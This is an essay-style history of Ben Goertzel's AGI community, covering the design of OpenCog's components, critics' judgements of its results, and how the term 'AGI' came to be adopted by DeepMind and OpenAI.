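# Critics and the legacy of Ben Goertzel's AGI community after deep learning

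## What Goertzel's community was and how its software was meant to work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. The largest technology companies now use the phrase freely, but in the late 1990s very few computer scientists worked openly towards building it. Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician born in 1966, was one of those who did. He had held university posts in mathematics, psychology and computer science before leaving to start a company. Over the next decade, he and a small circle of colleagues set up two firms, a research institute, an open-source software project and a yearly conference. They also turned "AGI", a phrase others had used before them, into the name of a field.

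The community's software combined a store of explicit statements, a logic for reasoning about them, a method for evolving small programs and a scheme for choosing what to process next. It had little in common with the large neural networks that came to dominate AI after 2012.

### From Webmind to OpenCog

Goertzel founded Webmind Inc., originally called Intelligenesis, in New York in 1997. It was based on the theory that a mind is a population of small agents that recognise patterns in the world and in one another, and the internet looked like hardware that could run a very large population of them. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a memoir of the company, describes seed money from a co-founder's family in early 1998, then private investors drawn by a newspaper column, and then venture capital from the internet boom. The staff grew to 130, including 60 in Brazil. To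 earn money in the meantime, the company sold text-classification software and tried to sell a program that predicted financial markets from the news.

By early 2001 the team had a version of its "AI Engine" in which all the modules ran together across many machines. It was very hard to tune because it had hundreds of interacting parameters, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to begin teaching it. The slowness also made tuning harder, because nobody could run enough experiments to find good settings. Webmind Inc. had planned to finish the engine in mid-2002, but according to the company, an overseas media firm pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment while arranging the bank transfer. The loss of that investment explains why Webmind closed when it did, on 2 April 2001, although the engine was already in trouble.

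Several of the same people carried on at a new company, Novamente. They included Cassio Pennachin, who had run the Brazilian team, and Pei Wang, a logician who had been Webmind's first paid employee. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) recount in *OpenCog Hyperon* that Novamente kept Webmind's philosophy but reorganized the software. Webmind had cycled through agents that each did part of the thinking. Novamente kept all knowledge in one shared store and cycled through a set of cognitive processes that acted on it. This design was better suited to ordinary computers, which keep memory separate from the processor.

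A nonprofit, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), operated alongside the company. It held a workshop for around 40 researchers in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. Later that year Springer published *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Goertzel and Pennachin. It carries a 2007 copyright, and most of its chapters date from 2002 and 2003. The community took a more permanent form in early 2008, when Novamente released large parts of its code as OpenCog, a free framework that outsiders could build on, and the University of Memphis hosted the first AGI conference from 1 to 3 March. The conference, AGI-08, listed 49 accepted papers. A journal followed in 2009. The AGI Society, a nonprofit registered in 2011, now runs the conference.

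### The quarrel with narrow AI

A shared complaint united these people more than any shared method did. They called most of their profession's work "narrow AI", meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. In the month Webmind closed, Goertzel (2001) was already objecting in *The Webmind AI Engine* that the field worked almost entirely on specialised problems, and he called the alternative "Real AI". *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) gave the alternative its lasting name and defined it loosely. An AGI would understand and control itself to a reasonable degree, solve varied problems in varied settings, and learn to solve problems it had not met when its makers built it.

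The editors acknowledged that narrow programs worked, but argued that these successes would not combine into a whole mind. They said the best way to build one aspect of a mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a complete system. For example, the designers of a chess program can choose a representation of the board that makes search fast, without having to make it readable by a language module. Fifty programs built this way for fifty tasks would have no shared representation.

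The argument is plausible, but the editors supported it with a general appeal to cognitive theory and practical experience, and the opposite view had some merit. Goertzel later recalled that as a teenager he was struck by how often a simple algorithm could do a job that seemed to need general intelligence, and that he understood why some researchers suspected the human mind was itself a collection of narrow tricks. If they were right, collecting such tricks would be a sensible research programme.

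The circle disagreed about what to build instead. Wang's NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) reasons about uncertain statements without using probability theory. Marcus Hutter contributed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer can run because it is uncomputable. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Peter Voss combined several neural learning algorithms, and Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve thousands of small neural circuits and wire them into an artificial brain. The volume from the 2006 workshop, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), includes a chapter in which four designers answer the same questions about their systems.

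The projects differed even in strategy. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field (Wang, 2007, revised as recently as February 2026), separates projects that start from one core technique and extend it, as NARS does, from projects that begin with an architecture and then design modules to fit. OpenCog is in the second group, so its success or failure is weak evidence about whether NARS or AIXI was a good idea.

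### The parts of OpenCog

OpenCog's central component is the **Atomspace**, the shared memory that every other component reads and changes. It is a network of nodes and links, both called Atoms. A node might stand for the concept "picture book", and a link might record that picture books are a kind of book. Unlike links in an ordinary network diagram, these can join more than two nodes and can point to other links, so the network can hold statements about statements, such as "Anna doubts that this book is short".

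Atoms also carry numbers, and the most important pair is *strength* and *confidence*. Strength is the estimated probability that a statement is true. Confidence is how certain that estimate is, and it grows with the evidence. A strength of 0.8 based on ten books has lower confidence than the same strength based on ten thousand.

**Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN)** is the component that derives new statements from old ones and works out the numbers to attach to them. Take a town library and three concepts: books for toddlers (A), picture books (B) and books under a hundred pages (C). The Atomspace already has a link from A to B and another from B to C. Deduction supplies the missing link from A to C. In the standard version of the rule, as Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain*, gives it, the strength of the new link is

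$$s_{AC} = s_{AB}\times s_{BC} + (1-s_{AB})\times r, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{s_C - s_B\times s_{BC}}{1-s_B}$$

- $s_{AB}$ is the share of toddler books that are picture books, here 0.8.
- $s_{BC}$ is the share of picture books that are short, here 0.9.
- $s_B$ and $s_C$ are "term probabilities", the shares of the whole library that are picture books (0.3) and short books (0.4).
- $r$ is the share of short books among the books that are not picture books, which the second equation works out from the other figures.

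The chance that a toddler book is a short picture book is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Short books make up 0.4 of the library, and short picture books make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so short books that are not picture books make up 0.13. Since 0.7 of the library is not picture books, about 0.13 / 0.7 = 0.186 of those books are short. Applying that share to the fifth of toddler books that are not picture books gives 0.2 × 0.186 = 0.037. The total is 0.757, so under the new link about 76% of toddler books are short.

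This works only if, once one knows whether a book is a picture book, learning that it is for toddlers doesn't change its likely length. That independence assumption is probably false in a real library, where toddlers get the shortest picture books. Goertzel concedes that the assumption is crude but says that rival probabilistic methods make similar ones. He also offers a second formula, which treats concepts as circles in a space of features and gives 0.72 for the same library.

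Term probabilities in PLN depend on context. "Cat" is a more probable term than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but far less probable in cosmic physics, so PLN needs a stated context before it can start. It also has to infer most term probabilities because nobody has counted them. Confidence falls as inferences are chained together. In the simplest treatment, the confidence of a conclusion is the product of the confidences of its premises, so a chain of ten links at 0.9 each ends at about 0.35.

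Wang's NARS does not use term probabilities, but it can give nearly the same result as PLN for the same two links. If each link has a confidence of 0.9, the NARS rule, as Goertzel states it, gives the conclusion a strength of about 0.73 and a confidence of 0.79. When the term probabilities are unknown, PLN does not use its second route and gives a strength of 0.72 and a confidence of 0.81. The product of strength and confidence is 0.58 in both systems. The two systems no longer agree once the term probabilities are well known.

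A single deduction is easy, but a useful conclusion may take dozens, and each could draw on any of many Atoms. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019) describes the rule engine that chains these steps together. It can work forwards from known statements, picking sources and rules at random, or backwards from a target, searching for rules that could produce it and then for the missing premises. In both directions, the number of possible paths grows very quickly.

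**Evolutionary program learning** deals with know-how, which is awkward to express as a list of statements. OpenCog's method is MOSES (meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search), which Moshe Looks presented at the 2006 workshop. It starts with a population of small programs, scores how well each performs the task, keeps the good ones and varies them. Plain evolutionary methods vary programs more or less at random, but MOSES estimates from the high scorers which components tend to go with success and uses those estimates to sample new candidates. The result is a short program that a person can usually read.

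**Attention allocation** determines where the computing power goes. Every Atom has a short-term importance, which guides how much processing it gets, and a long-term importance, which guides whether it stays in memory. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) breaks the short-term process into small steps, each of which picks an Atom, picks a neighbour linked to it, and transfers some importance from the first to the second. Importance thus spreads from whatever the system is working on to related matter, while a background process deletes Atoms whose long-term importance has fallen too low. This spreading substitutes for calculating an optimal allocation, which is possible in principle but would take an absurd amount of computation.

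### Why combine them

Each of these methods was known to scale poorly to large problems. Goertzel combined them in one system because of **cognitive synergy**, his thesis that general intelligence requires several learning and reasoning methods to help one another. On this account, a mind has different kinds of memory (for facts, procedures, episodes, goals and what deserves attention), each with its own way of creating knowledge. Each method runs into a combinatorial explosion specific to its kind of memory, and other methods can help it narrow the search. When the rule engine has too many paths to try, it can use importance values to choose which Atoms to try first. When MOSES would need a slow trial to score every candidate program, PLN can estimate from past cases which candidates are worth testing. The shared Atomspace is meant to make these exchanges efficient.

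In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) tried to define synergy exactly, starting with what it means for a process to be stuck. Roughly, two processes are in synergy if, when one is stuck, translating its problem into the other's terms, making progress there and translating the result back takes less work than continuing with the original method. This definition makes synergy something one could measure, but it does not show that general intelligence requires synergy or that OpenCog's components would have it. Goertzel presented the formalism as a step towards theorems of that kind.

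If the thesis is right and general intelligence appears only when all the parts work together, then a half-built system should show little of it, and its weak results are no evidence against the design. This makes the project hard to refute and its progress hard for outsiders to judge.

### The other way of building a mind

Deep learning starts with much less built in. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and "deep" means that there are many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights begin as random numbers. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats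 this with enormous quantities of data.

A large language model (LLM) is a big network of this sort, trained first to predict the next fragment of a text, then to follow instructions and solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Scaling means making the network larger and giving it more data and computing power. As developers scale a model, its prediction error falls along a curve regular enough for companies to plan by, and skills such as translation or programming improve although nobody wrote rules for them.

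An OpenCog designer specifies the types of node and link, the PLN formulas for deduction and many other kinds of inference, how importance spreads, the kinds of memory, and how processes help one another. Programmers typed the PLN formulas in by hand. Experience then fills in the strengths, confidences, importance values and evolved programs. A deep-learning designer specifies the arrangement of layers, the measure of error, the training procedure and the choice of data. The concepts, and whatever serves as inference rules, end up in the weights. If an LLM can get from A to B to C, it is because weights that do so predict text better or earned a higher score in later training. The resulting system is harder to interpret. Anyone can open an Atomspace and read why toddler books are rated as short, but finding the equivalent in billions of weights is a research project.

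Extra computing power lets OpenCog search further with the same rules, whereas in a neural network it allows training to produce a different and usually better set of internal methods.

In the early 1990s, Goertzel suspected that early prototypes had failed because they lacked scale, and Webmind's plans called for billions of agents. The company also tried to have its engine learn language by extracting patterns from text. Goertzel wrote in 2001 that this "didn't work very well", and the team fell back on databases of grammatical rules that linguists had compiled. He called this a partial solution, acceptable only if the system could later revise the rules from its own experience. LLMs later became fluent by learning from text, but they used a different kind of learning system and far more text.

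## What Novamente and OpenCog achieved, and how critics judged it

Novamente and OpenCog never came close to general intelligence, but developers used the software to control virtual animals, game characters and humanoid robots, and used individual components to analyze genetic and medical data. Supporters and critics disagree about how much these uses count as evidence for the design.

### Pets, game characters and robots

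In 2007 and 2008 Novamente built virtual animals for online worlds, which players could teach by example. The player showed a dog a trick such as fetching a ball, let it try, then rewarded or scolded it. Meanwhile the software searched for a small program whose behaviour matched the demonstration. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) also credits a Novamente agent with learning the names of objects and with selecting a picture of the object it wanted from its teacher.

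This was learning on a small scale. A virtual world can give the software a list of nearby objects and their positions, so the software doesn't have to find a ball in a camera image. Fetching also requires only a few kinds of action.

Goertzel reported in *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010) that he had nearly secured funding for a handful of people to work full-time on an OpenCog application for two years. This became a project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University to build OpenCog-controlled game characters. Around the same time, graduate students at Xiamen University were using OpenCog to control a robot. Developers later assembled some of OpenCog's parts into ROCCA (Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent), which operated in Minecraft. It looked for patterns in its experience and reasoned about them with PLN, according to the notes OpenCog publishes with its main code.

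OpenCog reached its largest audience through Sophia, a humanoid robot with a lifelike face that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics introduced in 2016. Goertzel was the company's chief scientist. Sophia gave interviews and appeared at conferences, and Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship in October 2017. Many viewers believed the robot could think. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who had built up Facebook's AI research, compared the performances to conjuring. Goertzel had already acknowledged that Sophia was not an AGI. He defended the showmanship by arguing that a smiling robot could make people feel AGI was possible, which an explanation of PLN could not.

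Sophia's operators used a prewritten script, a chatbot or OpenCog research software, depending on the occasion. Viewers therefore could not judge OpenCog from a fluent answer on stage unless they knew which of these had produced it. One of OpenCog's contributions was Ghost, a chatbot system that could also take in visual information and control a robot's movements. Combining speech, sight and movement in one robot was useful engineering, but it is weak evidence of reasoning, because people write the rules of such a chatbot in advance.

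### Components put to work on data

MOSES, which evolves small programs, was the easiest component to use by itself. OpenCog's developers applied it to genomics, where researchers often have thousands of measurements for each patient but few patients. MOSES can reduce such data to a short rule, for example that a patient is at risk if one gene is active and another is not. A biologist can then read the rule and look for a mechanism.

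Data of this kind also make it easy to find rules that fit only by chance. Suppose there are 20 patients, ten of them ill, and 10,000 genes that are each active or inactive at random. A rule of the form "ill if exactly one of these two genes is active" has about a one-in-a-million chance of classifying all 20 patients correctly. There are about 50 million pairs of genes, so nearly 50 such rules would look perfect. A rule is useful only if it also works on patients the program has not seen, and MOSES is worth choosing only if its rules do better on those patients, or are easier to interpret, than rules from standard statistical methods. Even if MOSES had clearly beaten those methods, it would only have been a good example of what the community itself called narrow AI.

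The work on language was closer to the original ambition. Webmind had resorted to grammatical rules compiled by linguists, but a later OpenCog project, led by Linas Vepstas, tried to learn such rules from plain text. It started by counting how often words occur together. Suppose "strong" is the left-hand word in one of every 500 word pairs, and "tea" is the right-hand word in one of every 400. By chance, "strong tea" would make up one pair in 200,000. If it makes up one in 10,000, it is 20 times as common as chance predicts, and the program treats the two words as linked.

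The program then links the words in each sentence so that the links are as strong as possible overall, and records what each word links to on its left and right. It puts words with similar records, such as "tea" and "coffee", in the same category. The categories work like parts of speech, and the permitted links between them form a grammar that a person can read.

### What the maintainers kept

By 2025 the maintainers of OpenCog's original code had divided it into parts worth developing and parts they called fossils. On the project page they describe the Atomspace as active, stable and supported, and they list the language-learning code under current research. The fossils include PLN, the rule engine that drove it, attention allocation, Ghost, the Sophia software and the original version of MOSES. The maintainers say these experiments were educational and supported some of the design ideas,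 but "turned out to be unworkable".

In their notes on the main code, they say that it has been obsolete since 2021, that some of it no longer compiles, and that what remains is "very far from" AGI. They prefer to think of it as a laboratory where students, professors and engineers tried out ways of combining AI systems.

The shared memory survived, but most of the methods meant to work together through it did not. This is a severe judgement on cognitive synergy as OpenCog Classic implemented it, from people who wanted the project to succeed. Others in the community draw a different conclusion. Goertzel was still publishing on PLN in 2024, and his team had moved on to Hyperon.

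### What outside reviewers could judge

Kotseruba and Tsotsos gave Novamente modest recognition by including it in their review of 84 cognitive architectures, or designs for a whole mind. They chose these from 195 that they found in earlier surveys and catalogues. To qualify, an architecture generally needed a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications, so Novamente's inclusion shows that it had progressed beyond a design.

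The review does not rank the architectures, and its findings show why ranking would be difficult. Each architecture starts from different assumptions about what cognition is. More than a third of the roughly 900 applications the reviewers counted were replications of psychological experiments, yet different architectures hardly ever replicated the same experiment. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle was the one task that a handful of them shared, and even then their designers compared them with different sets of human data. OpenCog's critics could fairly ask how it compared with its rivals, but the same question applied to almost any architecture in the review.

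The reviewers also complained that publications often contain too little detail for a reader to tell whether an ability comes from the architecture or from code written for one demonstration. This complaint applies directly to the pets and robots. If a programmer supplied most of what a virtual dog needed to fetch, the dog's success is evidence of the programmer's skill.

*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) is much more favorable, calling CogPrime, Goertzel's full design for OpenCog, the most promising route to AGI. Its argument starts from AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent. It claims that CogPrime does roughly what AIXI does, with PLN in place of the uncomputable part, and so inherits a theoretically proven design in a form that a computer can run. The paper rejects the main alternative, emulating a human brain, because the technology does not exist.

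Hutter's mathematical results about AIXI depend on an uncomputable procedure, which considers every computable explanation of what AIXI has observed and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Those results do not carry over to a system that uses PLN instead. Being computable is also a very weak merit, since every program ever run is computable. The paper bases its praise on the design and adds no evidence about performance.

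### The demand for evidence

OpenCog's roadmap put human-level AGI at around 2020, and the project's developers answered sceptics by separating two claims. The first was that the design would produce an AGI once fully built and tested. They supported this with intuitive arguments, some mathematics and some experimental results, but admitted that these did not amount to a proof. The second was that a team could build it within about a decade, because it needed no new conceptual breakthrough. They conceded that it might take twice as long, even with adequate funding.

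The distinction is useful because different evidence bears on each claim. A project might have a sound design but finish late, or finish on time with a system that does very little. Separating the claims doesn't make the forecast easier to believe, though, because it needs both to be true. Someone who gives the design a 20% chance of working, and the team a 30% chance of finishing on time if it does, should put the chance of success at 6%. The developers' evidence for the design was mostly about why each part ought to work. The sceptics wanted experience with the assembled system, which the developers could get only by building it.

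Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, based his doubts on the people who attended early AGI conferences. *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008) does not mention Novamente or OpenCog. It rates the average attendee at these conferences visibly above the average attendee at a mainstream AI conference, but below the leading names of mainstream AI. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the ablest researchers had come to understand how hard general intelligence was and had turned to problems they could solve, so those who still announced AGI projects were mostly people who had not grasped the difficulty. He therefore felt no alarm when another project promised general intelligence within five years.

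If the selection effect is real, a team's confidence gives outsiders little evidence about its chances, but the effect doesn't show whether a particular design works. Yudkowsky judged ability from conversation and the way people wrote, and explicitly set accomplishments aside. People also avoid unfashionable problems for reasons other than good judgement, such as the need to get a job. Yudkowsky allowed in the post that a crowd of researchers who shared their partial successes might stumble on AI, much as natural selection stumbled on human intelligence.

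### Search, memory and grammar

Critics faulted OpenCog's individual components on technical grounds. Its vision component could recognise handwritten digits but did not become a general vision system. Its language parser relied on hand-written rules, which fail on sentences their writers did not foresee. The Atomspace was hard to spread across many machines, and nobody filled it with a large body of everyday knowledge. Goertzel accepted in 2019 that progress had been slower than he had hoped, but maintained that the basic architecture was sound and said his team was working on the scaling problem.

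Some of these weaknesses might yield to more programming. The search problem goes deeper. Suppose PLN's rule engine has 20 possible inferences to choose from at each step, and the conclusion it wants is six steps away. The number of chains it might have to try is

$$20^6 = 64{,}000{,}000.$$

A computer that tried 10,000 chains a second would need almost two hours. A conclusion ten steps away has about ten trillion chains, which the same computer would need 32 years to try. Even a machine a thousand times as fast could search only two or three steps further in the same time.

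OpenCog's answer was to have its components guide the search. If attention allocation could cut the 20 options to four at each step, there would be only 4,096 six-step chains, which the same computer could try in under half a second. But the guidance has to be very accurate. If it keeps the right option 90% of the time at each step, the right chain has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of surviving all six steps, and about a 12% chance of surviving 20. So the case for OpenCog depends on how accurately its components could guide one another on realistic problems, not just on whether they could exchange information.

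In Novamente, an Atom stayed in working memory as long as it kept forming links and proving useful. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found it unclear whether working memory might grow too large under this rule without a further limit. They also worry that the field mostly tested its systems in small domains over short periods. Low estimates put human long-term memory at around 100,000 concepts, and they doubt that simple implementations could reach even that. Some rivals had tried to reach that scale, and one, built from simulated neurons, could represent more than 100,000 concepts from WordNet, a large dictionary database.

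Now that LLMs exist, it is easier to criticize OpenCog's language work for trying to extract a grammar at all. An LLM only has to predict the next fragment of text. This doesn't require settling how many parts of speech there are or assigning "tea" to one of them, so the LLM can use many weak regularities that don't fit any tidy rule. OpenCog's learner had to commit to links and categories, and an early mistake about which words belong together would distort everything it built on them.

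LLMs show that a system can become fluent without anyone extracting the grammar as a separate, readable object. Their success does not establish the stronger claim, made by some critics, that nobody can learn a formal grammar of a natural language from text. To predict text well, a model has to track grammar in some form, for instance to choose "is" or "are" to match a distant noun. OpenCog's developers wanted a readable grammar because PLN could reason with it. They took on a harder problem than fluency required, so the rest of the design had to justify the extra work.

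### Whether partial results can count

These disappointments need not trouble believers in cognitive synergy, who expect little from a half-built system. Goertzel defended this position at length in a 2014 survey of the field. He also argued that, for almost any intermediate test, somebody could build a narrow program that passes it without being a step towards general intelligence. Together, these arguments imply that neither a good score nor a bad one would prove much.

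The point about tests is strong, and the history of AI supports it. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, but the programs that mastered it could do nothing else. The point about half-built systems is harder to accept in its strict form. Damage to one region of a human brain often leaves many other abilities intact. The human brain also evolved through a long series of simpler brains, each of which had to be useful to its owner.

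Supporters who argue that weak results from a partial system do not count against the design cannot fairly cite successful demonstrations, such as a virtual dog that learns to fetch, as evidence of progress.

A milder version of the thesis, in which synergy is a matter of degree, avoids the problem. Two components should then already do better together than apart, and a small team could check this. It could give PLN problems that need chains of different lengths, and measure the total computing time with attention allocation switched off and then on. If there were real synergy, attention allocation would save more time than it used, and the saving would grow as the chains got longer. Goertzel's 2017 definition of synergy suits this kind of experiment because it compares the work needed with and without help from another process. A poor result would count against the version of OpenCog tested,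 without refuting every possible version.

### Whether money explains the record

The project's defenders usually cite a lack of resources. In 2012 the physicist David Deutsch argued that AGI research had got nowhere because nobody understood how minds create new explanations, and that the field needed a breakthrough in philosophy. Goertzel replied that the causes were more ordinary: computers had been too weak, funders had preferred narrow AI, and integrating many components into one system was difficult. In 2019 Vepstas compared AGI research with astronomy, where an amateur with binoculars can enjoy the night sky but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope.

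Money was indeed short. The Hong Kong project paid for a handful of people, and Novamente could fund only a little more OpenCog work by attaching it to commercial contracts. The maintainers still say that their commercial projects don't cover their expenses. The lack of money largely explains the unfinished components and the code that nobody had time to repair. It also helps explain why so much effort went into robots, finance and genomics, which paying customers wanted.

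Limited resources explain the rest less well. Webmind was well staffed and still ended with an engine too slow to teach, although the hardware of 2001 was partly to blame. More computers would not have made a search manageable when it grows twentyfold with every step. Testing whether two components help each other requires only a few people, a set of problems and some months of work.

Goertzel has pointed out that neural networks also went for decades without the funding and results their inventors had hoped for, and that their success looks inevitable only in hindsight. This is a good reason not to dismiss an idea because it is underfunded and unfashionable. But neural networks did not need enormous budgets to show results. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network on two consumer graphics cards and won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.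 They relied on decades of earlier research and a large collection of labelled images that others had paid for. Still, rivals could see exactly how much better the network did on a shared test, and the very large investments came afterwards.

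## How "AGI" went from a fringe label to the stated aim of DeepMind and OpenAI

OpenCog's code had few users outside the community that wrote it, but that community's term for its goal, "AGI", spread to the largest companies in the industry. OpenAI put the term into its charter in 2018, and in September 2026 its president told reporters he thought AGI had arrived.

### Where the word came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud worried about how such machines would affect the balance of power between states. He did not propose building one, and his paper did not start a research field.

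The phrase surfaced again around 2002, when Goertzel and Pennachin needed a title for their book. They had been calling it "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had previously worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wasn't very taken with it but liked the alternatives less, and he brought it into wider use. He learned only some years later of Gubrud's paper, which had used the phrase first.

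The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing as "AGI". Goertzel and Pennachin rejected his term because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a chess program as good as Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also had another meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

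Goertzel openly acknowledged that the new term was flawed, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others, so none is totally general, and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. At the 2010 AGI conference, he offered a formal definition that separated how general a system's intelligence is from how much intelligence it has. Most later users of the term dropped this distinction.

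Legg left the phrase "artificial general intelligence" out of his 2008 doctoral thesis, but its title, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was hardly more cautious.

### What the sceptics objected to

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Goertzel tells Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase". Legg has said that the subject put people on the "lunatic fringe" in the early 2000s, and that many people at conferences still rolled their eyes at it when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. A profile by Hal Hodson, reprinted by SPE, describes Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis stalling on stage in August 2010 just before he said "AGI".

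People who later succeeded have some reason to remember the scorn vividly, and Hodson was interpreting Hassabis's pause. But there is also testimony from the other side. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep-learning team and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

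People who dismissed AGI had several different objections, and Ng's joke expresses only one, that the goal was *premature*. Someone with this view can agree that AGI will exist one day, just as Ng allowed that people might one day crowd Mars. Others thought AGI was *impossible*. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, argued that human mathematical understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. A researcher with no opinion on either point could still find the goal *too vague to study*, because a field needs some way to tell whether it is making progress.

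Some of these objections have held up better than others. OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, counts against the view that computers can't do original mathematics. Penrose could reply that producing a correct proof doesn't require understanding, but then his objection no longer predicts anything about what machines will be able to do. The charge of prematurity was fair in 2002, when computers were weak and the community's own designs were not close to working, but it was much weaker by 2015. Better machines don't resolve the complaint about vagueness, and the events of 2026 strengthened it.

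### How the companies came to adopt it

Goertzel attributes the acceptance of the term "AGI" to the AGI conference, Legg's position at DeepMind, and a social circle that included the investor Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and readers of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

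Shane Legg is the most direct link between Goertzel's community and the labs. He proposed the term "AGI" and later co-founded DeepMind, whose stated aim was to build it. It is less clear that he gave the company that aim, because his co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy, a games designer and a neuroscientist, might well have pursued the same ambition under another name.

The link to Thiel and Yudkowsky is also well supported. Hassabis gave his August 2010 talk at the Singularity Summit, a yearly event run by Yudkowsky's nonprofit, which Thiel funded. He and Legg used the occasion to approach Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and that he played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. By then Yudkowsky wanted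 companies like OpenAI to stop, so Altman had little reason to flatter him.

The case that the conference contributed to this change is weaker. The conference kept the term "AGI" in use and gave its supporters somewhere to publish, and Google hosted the 2011 meeting on its campus. But DeepMind did not get its early money there, and its main method, training neural networks by reward, drew little from the architectures that Goertzel's circle presented.

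Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book in 2014 and Altman did so in early 2015, and that December they helped to launch OpenAI. The book spread the idea of AGI more than the term. Bostrom wrote mainly of "superintelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence", Altman's 2015 essay used "superhuman machine intelligence", and OpenAI's launch announcement used "human-level AI".

Goertzel's routes leave out the success of deep learning itself. That success explains much of what happened after DeepMind was founded, though not the founding itself, which came two years before the Toronto network won its image-recognition contest. In 2013 DeepMind trained networks of a single design on seven Atari games, giving them only the screen image and the score. They beat earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. Google bought the company a month later. DeepMind's Go program defeated one of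 the world's best players in 2016, and language models later began to do things that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

Goertzel's community and its neighbours supplied the name, one of DeepMind's founders and an introduction that led to early funding. Deep learning gave everybody else a reason to take the goal seriously. If neural networks had stalled after 2012, "AGI" would probably have remained the title of a small conference. Google and OpenAI would probably be pursuing much the same goal under another name even if that conference had never met.

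### What OpenAI's charter changed

OpenAI formally adopted the term in its charter of April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes this definition as the company's long-sought goal.

Goertzel and Pennachin had loosely defined AGI as a system that could learn to solve kinds of problems its makers had not foreseen, whereas OpenAI's charter defines it by the work it can do. A machine with the flexible mind of a four-year-old would be a major success under the older definition but would not meet OpenAI's, because a four-year-old can't do most paid work. A company could conceivably meet the charter's standard by training a system on one occupation after another, even if the system never learned an unfamiliar job by itself.

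An economic test was not a new idea. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military operations, and in 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that asked what share of human jobs machines could do. Such tests are attractive because they look measurable. The measurement is harder than it looks, though. Take an economy with 60 cleaners and carers who each earn $20,000 a year and 40 office workers who each earn $50,000. Software that outperforms all of the office workers and none of the others has taken on 40% of the jobs, but

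$$\frac{40\times 50{,}000}{40\times 50{,}000+60\times 20{,}000}=62.5\%$$

of the work by wages. Whether it does "most economically valuable work" depends on which of these one counts. The target also moves, because work that software does cheaply soon stops commanding a high price, and whatever people still do better becomes a larger share of the total.

According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set a crude test for AGI based on whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The test is precise, but a very good narrow product could pass it, and a general intelligence that its owners gave away would fail.

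In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, returned to something closer to Goertzel's distinction. Their *Levels of AGI* framework grades a system separately on how broad its abilities are and how well it performs. A chess engine can therefore be rated as superhuman but narrow, and an early chatbot can be rated as general but not very good.

### The charge that AGI is a brand or a creed

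In a 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the variety of AGI definitions is no accident, since most of them serve the financial interests of whoever offers them or the mystique of a fringe ideology. They also think "AGI" evokes an awesome power that "AI" lost through overuse in marketing. Their examples include the OpenAI charter, Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no one-sentence definition, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, leading office chants of "Feel the AGI!"

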